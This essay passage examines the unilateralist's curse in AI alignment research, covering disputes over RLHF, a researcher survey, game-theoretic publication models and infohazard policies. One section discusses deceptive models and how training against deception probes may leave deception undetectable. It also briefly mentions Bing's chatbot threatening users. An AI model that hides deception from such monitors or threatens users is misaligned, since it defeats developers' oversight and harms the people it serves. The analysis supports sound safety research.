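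The debate focused on ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF accounted for most of this effect. Christiano gave more weight to the free, convenient interface and to the fact that the public had not noticed how good the underlying models already were. He thought a model trained on good example conversations, without RLHF, would have had a similar effect.

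Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in early 2023. The critic, relying on a guess from outside Microsoft that the company had not used RLHF, took this as a sign that a chatbot needed RLHF to be sellable. Christiano thought Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly, because it repeated itself in a way that older models trained without RLHF did not. Neither knew exactly how Microsoft had trained it.

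Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they settled what they were measuring. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted that as plausible. He estimated that the ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic expected the new money to be spent more directly on AGI than most AI investment is, and worried about a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought AGI forward by a few days.

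Christiano was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. His critic pointed out that, before ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. If others would have done the work a few years later, both the project's benefits and its harm are smaller, because it only brought forward the commercial gains and the safety research that depended on RLHF. In that case, it did good only if safety researchers could use the extra time.

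Christiano conceded that he had expected the more ambitious methods, such as debate, to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but that they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else and picked up RLHF once the larger models existed. He found this the most convincing argument that the early work had mattered less than he had hoped. The argument reduces the benefit that would have to outweigh any acceleration, though it doesn't show that the work was harmful.

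RLHF is a clear example of a project whose sign is disputed, but a weak example of the unilateralist's curse. In 2017 only a few organisations had the engineers and computing power to train large models on human feedback. Most of the researchers who did not try it thought it impractical, and few seem to have considered it too dangerous. Their inaction was therefore little evidence of whether the project would do harm, and OpenAI did not override a group that had weighed the project and rejected it. The results of RLHF are nonetheless hard to undo, because by the time the dispute became public, companies had products that depended on the method and every competent laboratory knew how to use it.

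### What alignment researchers said in 2024

The debates over interpretability and RLHF involved a few unusually vocal people. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of a wider group of about 125 alignment researchers. Nearly all of them had seen an appeal on the online forum LessWrong, and the organisers, at the company AE Studio, offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 percent had been in the field for at least two years, though 18 percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

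Survey respondents generally disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done," and with another that described advancing capabilities and doing alignment research as "mutually exclusive goals". They rated their agreement on a five-point scale. But when asked to predict what the alignment community as a whole believed, they wrongly expected it to see the two kinds of work as incompatible.

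Roughly two thirds also supported pausing or slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues suggest that these answers may be consistent because companies are advancing capabilities so quickly that researchers think alignment work makes little difference to the pace. The survey's wording could also explain the answers. Almost any experiment has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so a respondent could reject a ban on all such work and still oppose publishing a finding with a large and obvious commercial use. The survey shows little support for a blanket rule, but respondents did not judge particular projects, so it doesn't show how many would have opposed publishing the work on induction heads.

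Researchers' mistaken predictions of their colleagues' opinions may matter more for the curse than the opinions themselves. Someone who withholds a result because she expects her colleagues to object may be wrong about what most of them think. The survey relied on volunteers from one forum, so it can't establish how common this is, and some readers doubted that the respondents resembled the people usually meant by "alignment researchers". Still, it suggests that researchers may misjudge opinion in their own field.

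### Using a model's internals to train it

By 2026 interpretability researchers were arguing about whether to use their tools in training as well as for study. One such tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity and estimates whether something such as deception is present. A developer can run the probe on a finished model as a check, and can also use it during training to lower the model's score whenever the probe detects deception.

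Many people in AI safety think this second use is a serious mistake. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a 2022 warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique", because developers who use it may lose their only way of noticing that a model is misbehaving.

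Suppose that 10 of every 100 models a company trains are deceptive, and that a probe detects 9 of the 10 and never flags an honest model. If the company uses the probe only as a check, it approves 91 models, of which 1, or about 1 percent, is deceptive. Now suppose it trains all 100 models against the probe, which makes 6 of the deceptive models honest but leaves the other 4 deceptive and undetected. The company has fewer deceptive models, but it approves all 100, so 4 percent of the models it approves are deceptive. On these figures, training against the probe would have to make about 9 of the 10 deceptive models honest to be as safe as using it only as a check.

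The dispute became heated when the interpretability company Goodfire announced that it wanted to develop such methods. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. The company wants to use interpretability to see what a model would learn from each example, and then keep only the parts the developer wants. In its example, a model trained on arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate would ordinarily learn both the arithmetic and the pirate talk, but with Goodfire's approach it would learn only the arithmetic.

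*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raised the standard objection that using an interpretability technique in training eventually makes the technique less reliable. Goodfire took the objection seriously but argued that it applies only to naive methods. The company had used a probe to train a model to make fewer false claims, and it reported that the method withstood a large amount of training and that the probe could still detect false claims in the finished model. This is evidence against the view that such training always ruins the probe, but it comes from a company that hopes to sell the approach, and it concerns only one kind of behaviour. A model that makes up a fact may have no tendency to conceal it, so the result may not generalise to deliberate deception.

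Goodfire also proposed keeping some interpretability methods out of training and using them only for testing. Methods used in training must take little compute because they run constantly, whereas a company can run a more demanding examination before it releases a model. In the example above, suppose a second method also catches nine deceptive models in ten, and that training against the first probe doesn't affect it. The share of deceptive models among those approved would then fall from 4 percent to about 0.4 percent. If the company kept both methods as checks, and their errors were independent, the share would be about 0.1 percent, but the company would have to discard or repair almost all of the ten deceptive models. The proposal depends on training not affecting the second method. According to the essay, the most successful interpretability tools so far are based on a shared assumption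 about how networks represent information, so training that defeats one of them may weaken the others.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on these methods without recommending that companies use them on their most advanced models. He argues that every kind of training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle why rewarding a model's outputs should be acceptable and rewarding its internal states forbidden. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internal states, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reason rather than only because it recognised that it was in training. Nanda thinks experiments are the way to answer the open question of how much such training damages other interpretability tools.

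Nanda also doesn't yet trust interpretability as a safety check, so he thinks researchers should not abandon a promising method to protect a check that may never work well. He is not entirely independent of Goodfire, whose essay thanks him and Potts for comments and discussions. But he and researchers at other safety organisations had worked on the subject themselves, and his argument doesn't depend on Goodfire's business plans, which he said he did not fully understand, or on the company itself.

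Several of Nanda's critics were less worried about the experiments than about how companies would use the results. If a method seemed to stop models from cheating on their tasks, they expected companies to adopt it unless someone had already proved that it weakened the safety checks. They thought companies should have to prove that it didn't. Nanda replied that it would be easy to find researchers to test for this effect, and that changing leading companies' complex training systems would be too much trouble without a large benefit. A critic answered that the simpler changes would take only a few days.

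Byrnes takes a position between the two. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward use of interpretability in training today's language models. But he thinks that an AI built more like a human brain, with separately learned beliefs and desires, might avoid the most obvious problem, because a reward based on its beliefs would change its desires without directly changing the beliefs. He later added that the system could still stumble on undetected bad behaviour and learn to repeat it. He considers the approach worth studying but accepts that it may never work.

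Anyone with an openly available model can do the basic research, and several groups already had, but only about five companies could use the method on the most advanced models. Nanda expected those companies to be able to rediscover Goodfire's methods for at most about $25 million, so Goodfire's restraint would probably delay them rather than stop them. This weakens the objection to Goodfire in particular but not the objection to the practice, because if five companies can each decide to use the method, the most confident of them may do so while the others wait.

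A company can stop using a method in its next model, but it may not know that it should. If training has weakened the check that would reveal a deceptive model, a company that wrongly judged the method safe may see good test results and take them as confirmation.

This dispute comes closer to the curse than the earlier ones because the people involved largely share an aim, and some of those who could do the research think that others should not. Commercial interest complicates the comparison, since Goodfire's investors presumably expect a return whether the work helps or harms. The disagreement is also partly about facts that experiments could settle. Many critics would have less reason to oppose a method if an experiment showed that it left a range of other checks intact, and Nanda would have less reason to support it if the experiment showed that it weakened those checks.

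### How many people could act

In 2017, only a few organisations could train models with human feedback, while thousands of people can now study a model's internals. Goodfire expects AI agents to become strong at interpretability research. If such agents can run experiments that now require a skilled team, even more groups will be able to make a given discovery and decide whether to publish it. This is an inference, and none of the three disputes shows it happening.

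More groups would not necessarily mean more independent judgments. With a hundred independent groups, at least one is almost certain to start the basic model's harmful project, which has a value of −1. If half of the variance in the groups' errors has a common source, the chance falls to 84 percent. If every group relies on the same AI model's assessment, the groups behave like the single camp of researchers described earlier, and adding more of them does not change the chance that the project starts.

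Automation could also make a published idea easier to reproduce on an openly available model, but it would not give an outside group access to the systems a leading company uses to train its models. Where the work becomes easy, withholding a result would delay others less, because another group could find it sooner. A researcher who withholds a result for a year in the hope that safety work will catch up might gain only a few months.

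## Discounting one's own optimism and deferring to others

In the disputes over interpretability, human feedback and training on model internals, nobody had the authority to decide for the whole field, so a researcher who worries about the curse may have to correct for it alone. Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for doing so. Under this principle, an actor in a unilateralist situation who wants what is best for everyone should become less ready to act alone until the group's bias disappears, meaning that if everyone followed the same policy, one would expect neither too many initiatives nor too few. Likewise, people who can veto an initiative should be less ready to block it.

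The principle sets a target but does not specify how to reach it. An actor can become less optimistic about the project, or she can keep her opinion and change only what she does. Both are forms of *deference*, which means giving others' judgment more weight than one's own.

### What everyone else's silence implies

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to publish a technique that several other groups also hold. If any of them publishes, the technique becomes public whatever she does. Her choice changes the outcome only in the *decisive case*, where nobody else would publish, so she should estimate the value of publishing in that case. Every other group would then have examined the technique and held back, which suggests that she has overestimated the value of publishing it.

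The researcher supposes that the others have declined, even if she does not know it, because her decision makes a difference only if they have. Bidders who understand the winner's curse reason in the same way. They ask what the item would be worth if theirs were the highest bid, and so they bid less than their own estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in a simple case. The true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a project is as likely to be harmful as beneficial before anyone examines it. Each actor's estimate contains an independent error with the same standard deviation. The actors know all this, how many of them there are, and that the others follow the same rule. A lone actor should go ahead whenever her estimate is above 0. Two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should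 each require one above 1.

The figure for four actors combines two corrections. Because true values and errors vary equally, half of any estimate is on average error, so an actor whose estimate is 1 should expect a value of only 0.5 even if nobody else could act. If she also supposes that three others had estimates below 1, the expected value falls to 0. If her estimate is any lower, she should expect the project to do harm in the one case where her choice matters.

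If all four apply this threshold, a project worth −1 goes ahead about 9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when each acts on any favourable estimate. But they also miss a project worth +1 about 6 percent of the time, which would almost never happen if each acted on any favourable estimate. The rule is reversed when any one of four reviewers can veto a project. Each should then suppose that the other three approve, and block the project only if her own estimate is below −1.

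*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the same reasoning to timing. If a group would publish in January and nobody else would publish before June, being first is some evidence that January is too early. The further ahead the group would be, the stronger the evidence. The essay adds that an actor who finds herself alone has some reason to doubt her competence as well as her estimate.

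The essay also suggests simpler precautions for someone who cannot consult anyone, such as requiring more confidence than usual or accepting less risk, but acknowledges that these give little guidance on how much confidence to require or how much risk to accept. Reasoning from the case where one's own choice is decisive does answer this, but only for someone who can say how the others would have behaved.

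### What happens when everyone reasons this way

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, works out what follows if all the actors consider the decisive case and know that the others do too. Its mathematics comes from a model of juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), in which a jury can convict only if it is unanimous. One juror can therefore prevent a conviction, just as one researcher can publish a paper. A juror who leans towards acquittal may reason that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. In that case they probably have good evidence of guilt, so she votes to convict as well. The paper shows that such reasoning can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

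In the LessWrong version, n researchers can each write the same paper, and it becomes public if at least one of them does. Publication is initially equally likely to be good or bad. Each researcher has a private signal, her own impression of which it is, and the signal is right with probability p. Publishing a bad paper and suppressing a good one are equally serious mistakes. The researchers cannot talk to one another. The goal is to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no researcher could do better by changing only her own.

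Suppose that everyone publishes if her signal is favourable and stays silent if it is not. A researcher with a favourable signal considers the decisive case. The other n − 1 researchers are silent, so all of them must have unfavourable signals. By Bayes' rule, the probability that publication is good is then

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

Her favourable signal cancels one of the unfavourable ones, which leaves n − 2 signals against publication. If signals are 75 percent accurate, each remaining signal multiplies the odds against publication being good by three. With three researchers, the probability that publication is good is 25 percent. With fifteen, the odds against it are 3^13 to one, or about 1.6 million to one. She should stay silent despite her favourable signal, so acting on one's own signal is not an equilibrium when there are three or more researchers.

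Universal silence is not an equilibrium either. If the others would stay silent whatever their signals, a researcher with a favourable signal can learn nothing about the paper from their silence. Based on her own signal alone, she would conclude that publication is 75 percent likely to be good, and publish.

The post finds an equilibrium between these extremes. Researchers with unfavourable signals stay silent, and those with favourable signals publish with some probability x. Economists call this a mixed strategy, because it leaves part of the decision to chance. A researcher will leave the decision to chance only if publishing and staying silent look equally good to her, so x must make the others' silence just informative enough to cancel her own favourable signal. If publication is good, each of the others stays silent with probability 1 − px. If it is bad, each stays silent with probability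 1 − (1 − p)x. The two pieces of evidence cancel when

((1 − (1 − p)x) / (1 − px))^(n − 1) = p / (1 − p)

With fifteen researchers and 75 percent accurate signals, the right-hand side is 3 and x is 0.145. Each researcher with a favourable signal therefore publishes about 15 percent of the time.

If the paper is harmful, each researcher has a 25 percent chance of receiving a misleading signal and publishes in 14.5 percent of those cases, which gives an overall chance of 3.6 percent. The chance that at least one of the fifteen publishes is 43 percent. The table compares this equilibrium with other ways of using the same fifteen signals. Its last column gives the overall error rate when good and harmful papers are equally common.

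| Rule | Harmful paper published | Good paper missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on her own signal | 99% | almost never | 49% |
| Mixed strategy | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One person decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational actors avoid the near-certainty of harm that the basic model predicts for large groups. Adding more of them hardly changes the result, since the two error rates settle at about 42 and 19 percent as n grows. But the fifteen still do worse than one of them deciding alone, even though their combined evidence is enough to be right 98 percent of the time. Reasoning carefully about the others' silence is much less useful than hearing what they think.

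The balance between the two errors depends on the stakes. If a bad paper does twice as much harm as a good one does good, as in the earlier example of the obedient model and the two threat models, the probability of publishing on a favourable signal falls to about 6 percent. The group then publishes a harmful paper 19 percent of the time but misses a good one 52 percent of the time. When a missed opportunity is much worse than a mistaken publication, each researcher can be right to act on her own signal. With three researchers whose signals are 60 percent accurate, publication is 40 percent likely to be good in the decisive case. That is enough if the benefit is so large that they would publish at any probability above 10 percent.

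These results depend on the researchers being unable to talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added communication and mistrials to the jury model and found general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

It is also strange to ask a researcher to leave publication to chance, and she has little incentive to do it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is an equilibrium. But if that strategy involves chance, any one actor can make definite choices instead of random ones without changing the expected result. Suppose one of the fifteen researchers starts publishing whenever her signal is favourable. The chance that a harmful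 paper appears rises from 43 to 55 percent, the chance of missing a good one falls from 18 to 5 percent, and the overall error stays at 30 percent. She gains nothing by following the shared strategy, but if all fifteen do the same as her, a harmful paper is almost certain to appear.

A researcher who can tell a strong case from a marginal one doesn't need to randomize. She can use a threshold like the one for four actors and act only when her evidence is unusually good.

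### When the assumptions fail

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation reliably, and point out that the value of a real project rarely reduces to one number. The LessWrong post cites some evidence from juries and auctions that people can. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made a decision like a jury's. When the equivalent of conviction required a unanimous vote, many people voted for it even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. The post also cites a study of federal auctions in which firms corrected well for the winner's curse.

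The participants in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues only partly corrected for the curse, and *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* cites this as a reason not to expect people to correct for it by default. Alignment researchers are probably more like those participants than like the bidding firms, because they rarely suffer the consequences of their own mistakes.

Another objection is that researchers have different priors, so they would disagree even before seeing any evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors cannot keep disagreeing once each knows what the others believe and all of them know this. Bostrom and colleagues consider the assumption of identical priors problematic. Priors also affect how cautious an actor should be. If the average project were worth +1 instead of zero, the threshold for four actors would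 fall from 1 to about 0.55. People who disagree about whether alignment projects are usually beneficial will therefore disagree about how much to discount.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* replies that the main argument does not need identical priors, especially when signals are accurate. This is convincing in the extreme case, because odds of 1.6 million to one would overwhelm almost any prior, but less so when the others' silence reflects their priors instead of their evidence. The weight of each colleague's silence depends on how much more likely that colleague was to hold back from a bad project than from a good one.

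Suppose a researcher is 75 percent confident that a project is good, and fourteen colleagues could also have started it but didn't. If each colleague, deciding independently, would have passed up a good project 80 percent of the time and a bad one 90 percent of the time, their inaction should lower her confidence to 37 percent. But most of them may never have considered the project. If each would have left a good project undone 99 percent of the time and a bad one 99.5 percent of the time, her confidence should fall only to 74 percent. A colleague whose threat model rules out anything that makes AI more obedient would have held back in either case, so that colleague's inaction is no evidence about whether the project is good.

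To know how much to discount her own optimism about a project, a researcher has to find out why nobody else has done it. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* recommends asking whether others have had the idea and, if they have, why they didn't act on it. If they only thought it was impractical, as most did with training on human feedback in 2017, their inaction is little evidence that the project is harmful.

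The actors may also not know how many of them there are. A wrong count matters less in the model with graded estimates than in the model with favourable and unfavourable signals, because the threshold for graded estimates rises slowly with the number of actors. It is 1 for four actors and, by the same method, about 1.8 for twenty. In the model with favourable and unfavourable signals, thirty researchers who each believe they are one of fifteen publish a harmful paper 67 percent of the time, and fifteen who each believe they are one of thirty fail to publish a good one 43 percent of the time.

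The most damaging objection seems to be that discounting fails if only careful people do it. Suppose ten of the fifteen researchers decide never to publish, while the other five publish whenever their own signals are favourable. A harmful paper still appears 76 percent of the time, down from 99 percent when all fifteen act on their own signals. The decision is also left entirely to the people who thought least about the curse.

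But a careful researcher still has no reason to give up her caution. Her choice matters only if the careless researchers have declined too, and since they would have acted on any favourable estimate, their declining is stronger evidence against the project than a cautious person's would be. In the model with four actors, if the other three go ahead on any estimate above zero, the fourth should require an estimate of about 2.5 instead of 1. Her caution prevents few good projects, because the others will start most of them anyway, but it also doesn't protect the field much.

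By the same argument, researchers should be bolder when their peers are too cautious. If everyone else would hold back from almost any project, their inaction is weak evidence against a particular one, and a researcher with good evidence for it should act on that evidence. Bostrom and colleagues accept that conformity makes matters worse where people are already biased against acting alone.

How much to discount one's optimism also depends on what checks follow the decision. Armstrong, in his 2016 reply to the original paper, gives the example of a researcher who screens molecules by computer and finds a promising malaria treatment that may have side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages meant to detect such dangers. The designers of leaded petrol in the 1920s had no effective regulator to check their work, so they should have been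 much more careful. By this reasoning, a researcher can be fairly relaxed about proposing an internal experiment that others will review before anything leaves the laboratory. She should discount her optimism much more before posting the result online, because nobody reviews it after that.

### Complying in action

Bostrom and colleagues also describe *moral deference*, in which the researcher lets the group decide what she does but keeps her own beliefs. Their slogan for it is "comply in action, defy in thought." She can still believe that the project is good and try to persuade the others, but she doesn't start it without them. Her stated opinion then remains independent evidence for anyone who asks.

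Such a rule can work even if it chooses who decides by a trait unrelated to good judgment, such as height. Suppose researchers agree that only the tallest person able to carry out a project may decide whether to do so, and she goes ahead if she thinks its value is above zero. With five actors and a project worth −1, the chance of a mistaken start falls from 58 percent to 16 percent, the same as if only one person could act. The rule removes the bias without improving anyone's judgment, because a favourable opinion from any of the other four no longer counts.

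The rule also loses the benefit of five opinions. It would miss a project worth +1 in 16 percent of cases, and it gives no protection if the tallest person is biased. Bostrom and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt it. But it beats the mixed strategy in the model with fifteen researchers, where letting one person decide reduces the overall error from 30 to 25 percent. Armstrong had anticipated in a 2012 report that actors might do better with different roles than with identical strategies.

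Under a more practical rule, a researcher goes ahead only if she predicts that a majority of those able to do the project would vote for it. This replaces a real vote when she cannot hold one, perhaps because she does not know who the others are or because describing the project would reveal something dangerous. If five actors all predict the vote correctly, a project worth −1 goes ahead only 3 percent of the time.

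Researchers who follow the rule of acting only when they expect majority support will sometimes misjudge that support. Suppose a majority would oppose a project, and each of five researchers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly predicting approval. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent, and for fifteen researchers it is 79 percent. This creates a second unilateralist situation, in which the person who most overestimates the others' support decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues still expect the rule to help when predictions are imperfect, provided the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic. A researcher can add some protection by going ahead only if she expects support well above half.

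The survey by Berg and colleagues gives some idea of how well alignment researchers make such predictions. Respondents predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising, placing interpretability and tests of models' abilities near the top and more theoretical work near the bottom. They were less accurate about the questions that decide whether a project looks harmful. They overestimated their colleagues' opposition to work that might advance capabilities, and wrongly expected most colleagues to think that AGI would arrive within five years.

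People often assume that others share their views, and an enthusiast who does so will overestimate support for her project. Respondents to this survey instead overestimated how alarmed their colleagues were. If researchers also overestimate their colleagues' alarm about particular projects, those who follow the predicted-majority rule will hold back some work that most of the field would have accepted.

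A researcher might want to train a small, openly available model against a probe that detects deception, and then publish the method. To predict the vote, she could read what people have written about the practice. But people who write about it usually feel strongly, and most people able to do the work have probably written nothing. She could also look at what other groups have done, though a group that hasn't tried the method may just have lacked the time. Surveys include people who haven't written about the practice, but they rarely cover anything so specific.

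It may help to divide her colleagues by threat model and ask how each group would judge the method. Someone who mainly fears deceptive AI and relies on probes to catch it might oppose the method, while someone who distrusts probes might see little to lose. She then needs only a rough idea of each group's size. She should predict the vote on publishing the method separately from the vote on running the experiment, since many who would welcome the experiment might want to see its results before companies can use them.

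### Whom to count as a peer

The predicted-majority rule counts everyone who could carry out the project. Bostrom and colleagues note that these people are often fairly easy to identify, but that counting only them leaves out some people who could have learned to do the work and chose not to because they thought it harmful. Leaving them out shifts the vote towards those who favour the project.

The effect can be large. Suppose a hundred informed researchers are evenly divided over a line of work, and four in five supporters acquire the skills to do it, compared with one in five opponents. Forty supporters and ten opponents can then do the work. A researcher who correctly predicts how these fifty would vote finds 80 percent support, even though half of the original hundred consider the work harmful. If she knew these rates, she could restore the even split by counting each opponent as five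 people and each supporter as one and a quarter.

A researcher will rarely know how much selection has skewed her colleagues' opinions, but she can often tell in which direction. People who specialise in interpretability mostly think it helps, so they are poor judges of whether the field should publish its findings. Selection also affects alignment research as a whole. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely has less reason to enter the field, and someone who concludes that alignment work mainly speeds up AI development has a reason to leave it. A poll of alignment researchers will probably include too few people from both groups. Their absence may skew the poll in opposite directions, since the first group might see little danger in publishing a technique and the second might see a great deal.

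Professional closeness can mislead in the same way. When critics questioned experiments that could have made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied partly on reviews by people whose priorities closely matched their own. Armstrong points out that such reviews were designed for ordinary research problems and may not suit a small chance of an extreme disaster. Reviewers this close to the researchers are also likely to share their errors.

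The answer can depend greatly on who is asked. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion towards all sentient beings, asked a panel of fourteen researchers and then a wider online community to rate statements about alignment from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). One statement was that preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale deserves additional effort more than preventing existential catastrophe does. The average rating was +1.2 from the panel and −1.2 from the community.

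The two groups also differed on whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. 84 percent of the community agreed that they will, while the panel was close to evenly split. A researcher deciding whether to risk those tools by using them in training could therefore find broad pessimism about them or no clear view, depending on which group they consulted. Neither group is a fair sample of the field. CaML warns that its panel was probably unusually interested in animals and suffering, and the community voted on a forum for effective altruists, although CaML also advertised the polls elsewhere.

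Widening the group brings in people who know less about the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts from safety research, academia and industry. Participants needed graduate-level coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience with it. The survey also asked how familiar they were with safety research, since people can qualify as experts on AI without having studied the risks. Such a person may be a good judge of whether a technique will make models more capable but have no considered view on whether it will make a takeover less likely, so her opinion should count for more on the first question.

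Bostrom and colleagues mention that one could count the views of everyone the project would affect. In their example, two of the three people able to carry out an initiative favour it, while almost all of the millions who would live with the consequences think it harmful. The case for including those millions is partly moral and does not depend on their being good forecasters. AI affects nearly everyone, but very few people have an opinion about probes or induction heads. A researcher can perhaps predict how they feel about accepting a small risk of catastrophe for a given benefit, but she can hardly predict how they would vote on her paper.

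There is also a case for leaving some people out of the vote. If four of five nations able to cool the planet agree to follow a majority vote, and the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others. The argument is weaker when the vote is only imagined. A company that will use a training method regardless of what anyone thinks has not earned a say, but its engineers may have evidence about the method that nobody else has.

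Bostrom and colleagues do not specify who should vote. A researcher can at least check whether her answer depends on this by predicting how most people would vote among those able to do the project, among alignment researchers with other threat models, and among machine learning researchers outside the field. If all three groups would approve, the result is unlikely to come from selecting voters who already favor the work. If only the people who already do this kind of work would approve, she has learned little more than that they chose to do it.

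## Consulting others and limiting who sees the results

A researcher can describe a project to her colleagues and ask how they would vote on it, instead of guessing. They may know of a risk or use that she has missed. Bostrom notes that information hazards are easy to overlook because they are often subtler than physical dangers. For example, an engineer might see that a company could use a tool for locating concepts inside a network to find parts it could discard, making the network cheaper to run. If the researcher hadn't thought of that use, learning about it could correct her estimate of the project's value. She can also correct the engineer's estimate if he has misunderstood how the tool works.

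Discussion helps less when people hold different threat models. Two colleagues who fear different catastrophes can share everything they know about a technique and still disagree about publishing it, because what they know between them doesn't settle which danger is greater.

In a variation on the basic model, five researchers are considering a project worth −1. Half of the variance in each researcher's error comes from facts that the others could supply, and half from their own threat model, which discussion won't change. If they never talk, at least one goes ahead 58 percent of the time. If they share every fact and then each act on their own judgment, the figure is still 37 percent. If they vote after the discussion and all accept the result, it falls to about 2 percent. So consultation helps most when people agree in advance to be bound by the result.

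### Asking before acting

It is best to ask others before the work begins, when a refusal won't waste months of effort. Conjecture, a company working on alignment, has an *Internal Infohazard Policy* under which the leader of each new project meets an appointed coordinator at the outset. They establish what information the project covers, in what form it already exists, who knows about it and who should, and how widely to share it. But some results turn out to have uses that nobody foresaw, and a researcher can't take back what she has posted, so she should ask again before posting anything.

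Who she asks matters as much as when she asks. Alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, writing about publication in 2023, advise people who are unsure to ask someone more senior. They also tell newcomers not to worry much about a first project done without a mentor, because it is very unlikely to be dangerous. But asking someone senior doesn't help if that person makes the same mistakes as the researcher. A reviewer whose errors are independent of hers will wrongly approve a project worth −1 about 16 percent of the time. If half of the variance in their errors has a common source, he will approve 39 percent of the harmful projects that she has already mistaken for good ones. She therefore needs at least one reviewer with a different threat model from hers, and someone who builds large models and can judge what an engineer would do with the result.

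She can also defeat the purpose of consulting others by asking one person after another until someone approves. If the project is worth −1, she has a 58 percent chance of getting approval from at least one of five independent reviewers, the same as the chance that at least one of five independent actors would start it. She may keep asking because she sincerely believes that she has answered each reviewer's objections before approaching the next. To avoid this problem, she can name all her reviewers in advance, collect their opinions separately, and tell any later reviewer how many have already said no.

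The reviewers need to know what the result would let someone do, who else has it or is close to it, and exactly what the researcher plans to release. It helps if she asks them about the experiment and the publication separately, and asks what they expect to happen before asking how bad it would be. Otherwise she can't tell whether an objection rests on a fact she has missed or on a threat model she already knew they held.

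She should also decide beforehand which objections would stop her. With three independent reviewers and a majority rule, a project worth −1 gets through 7 percent of the time, and a project worth +1 is blocked equally often. If any one of the three can stop her, the harmful project gets through only 0.4 percent of the time, but the good one is blocked 40 percent of the time. The reviewers' reasons can matter more than the vote count, however. A single reviewer who shows that her code would halve the cost of training a model has given her a better reason to stop than two who dislike the whole line of research.

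### When the question gives the idea away

Asking for advice about a dangerous idea means telling more people about it, which makes a leak more likely. Conjecture's staff calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance, it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent it falls to 4 percent.

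The same arithmetic applies to reviewers. The table below assumes that they are independent and decide by majority.

| Reviewers | Wrongly approve a project worth −1 | Someone leaks, if each is 99% reliable | Someone leaks, if each is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% | 23% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 9% | 37% |

If each reviewer has a 95 percent chance of keeping the idea secret, expanding the panel from three to nine cuts wrongful approvals by about six percentage points but raises the chance of a leak by 23 points. A small panel is therefore better for a hazardous idea, unless the reviewers are exceptionally discreet. If the idea is harmless, a leak does no damage, and the only drawback of a small panel is a less reliable verdict.

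The researcher can reduce the risk by describing the result in steps. She might first say that she has a way to train networks faster, and explain the method only if the reviewer's answer depends on it. Even the first step reveals something. Conjecture counts it as a leak if outsiders even learn that the company is interested in using a published technique to speed up training, because this draws attention to the technique. The company prefers talking about secret projects to writing about them, and warns staff that an online document may preserve text they have deleted. A reader of Conjecture's policy suggested preparing statements in advance and having colleagues check what they reveal, so that nobody has to improvise at a conference.

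Software engineers handle a similar problem by telling a program's maker privately about a security flaw and publishing only after the maker has had time to fix it. This procedure suits a flaw in one company's safety test quite well, but not a general way to make AI more capable, because nobody can issue a fix for that and the researcher would naturally be notifying a company that could use it.

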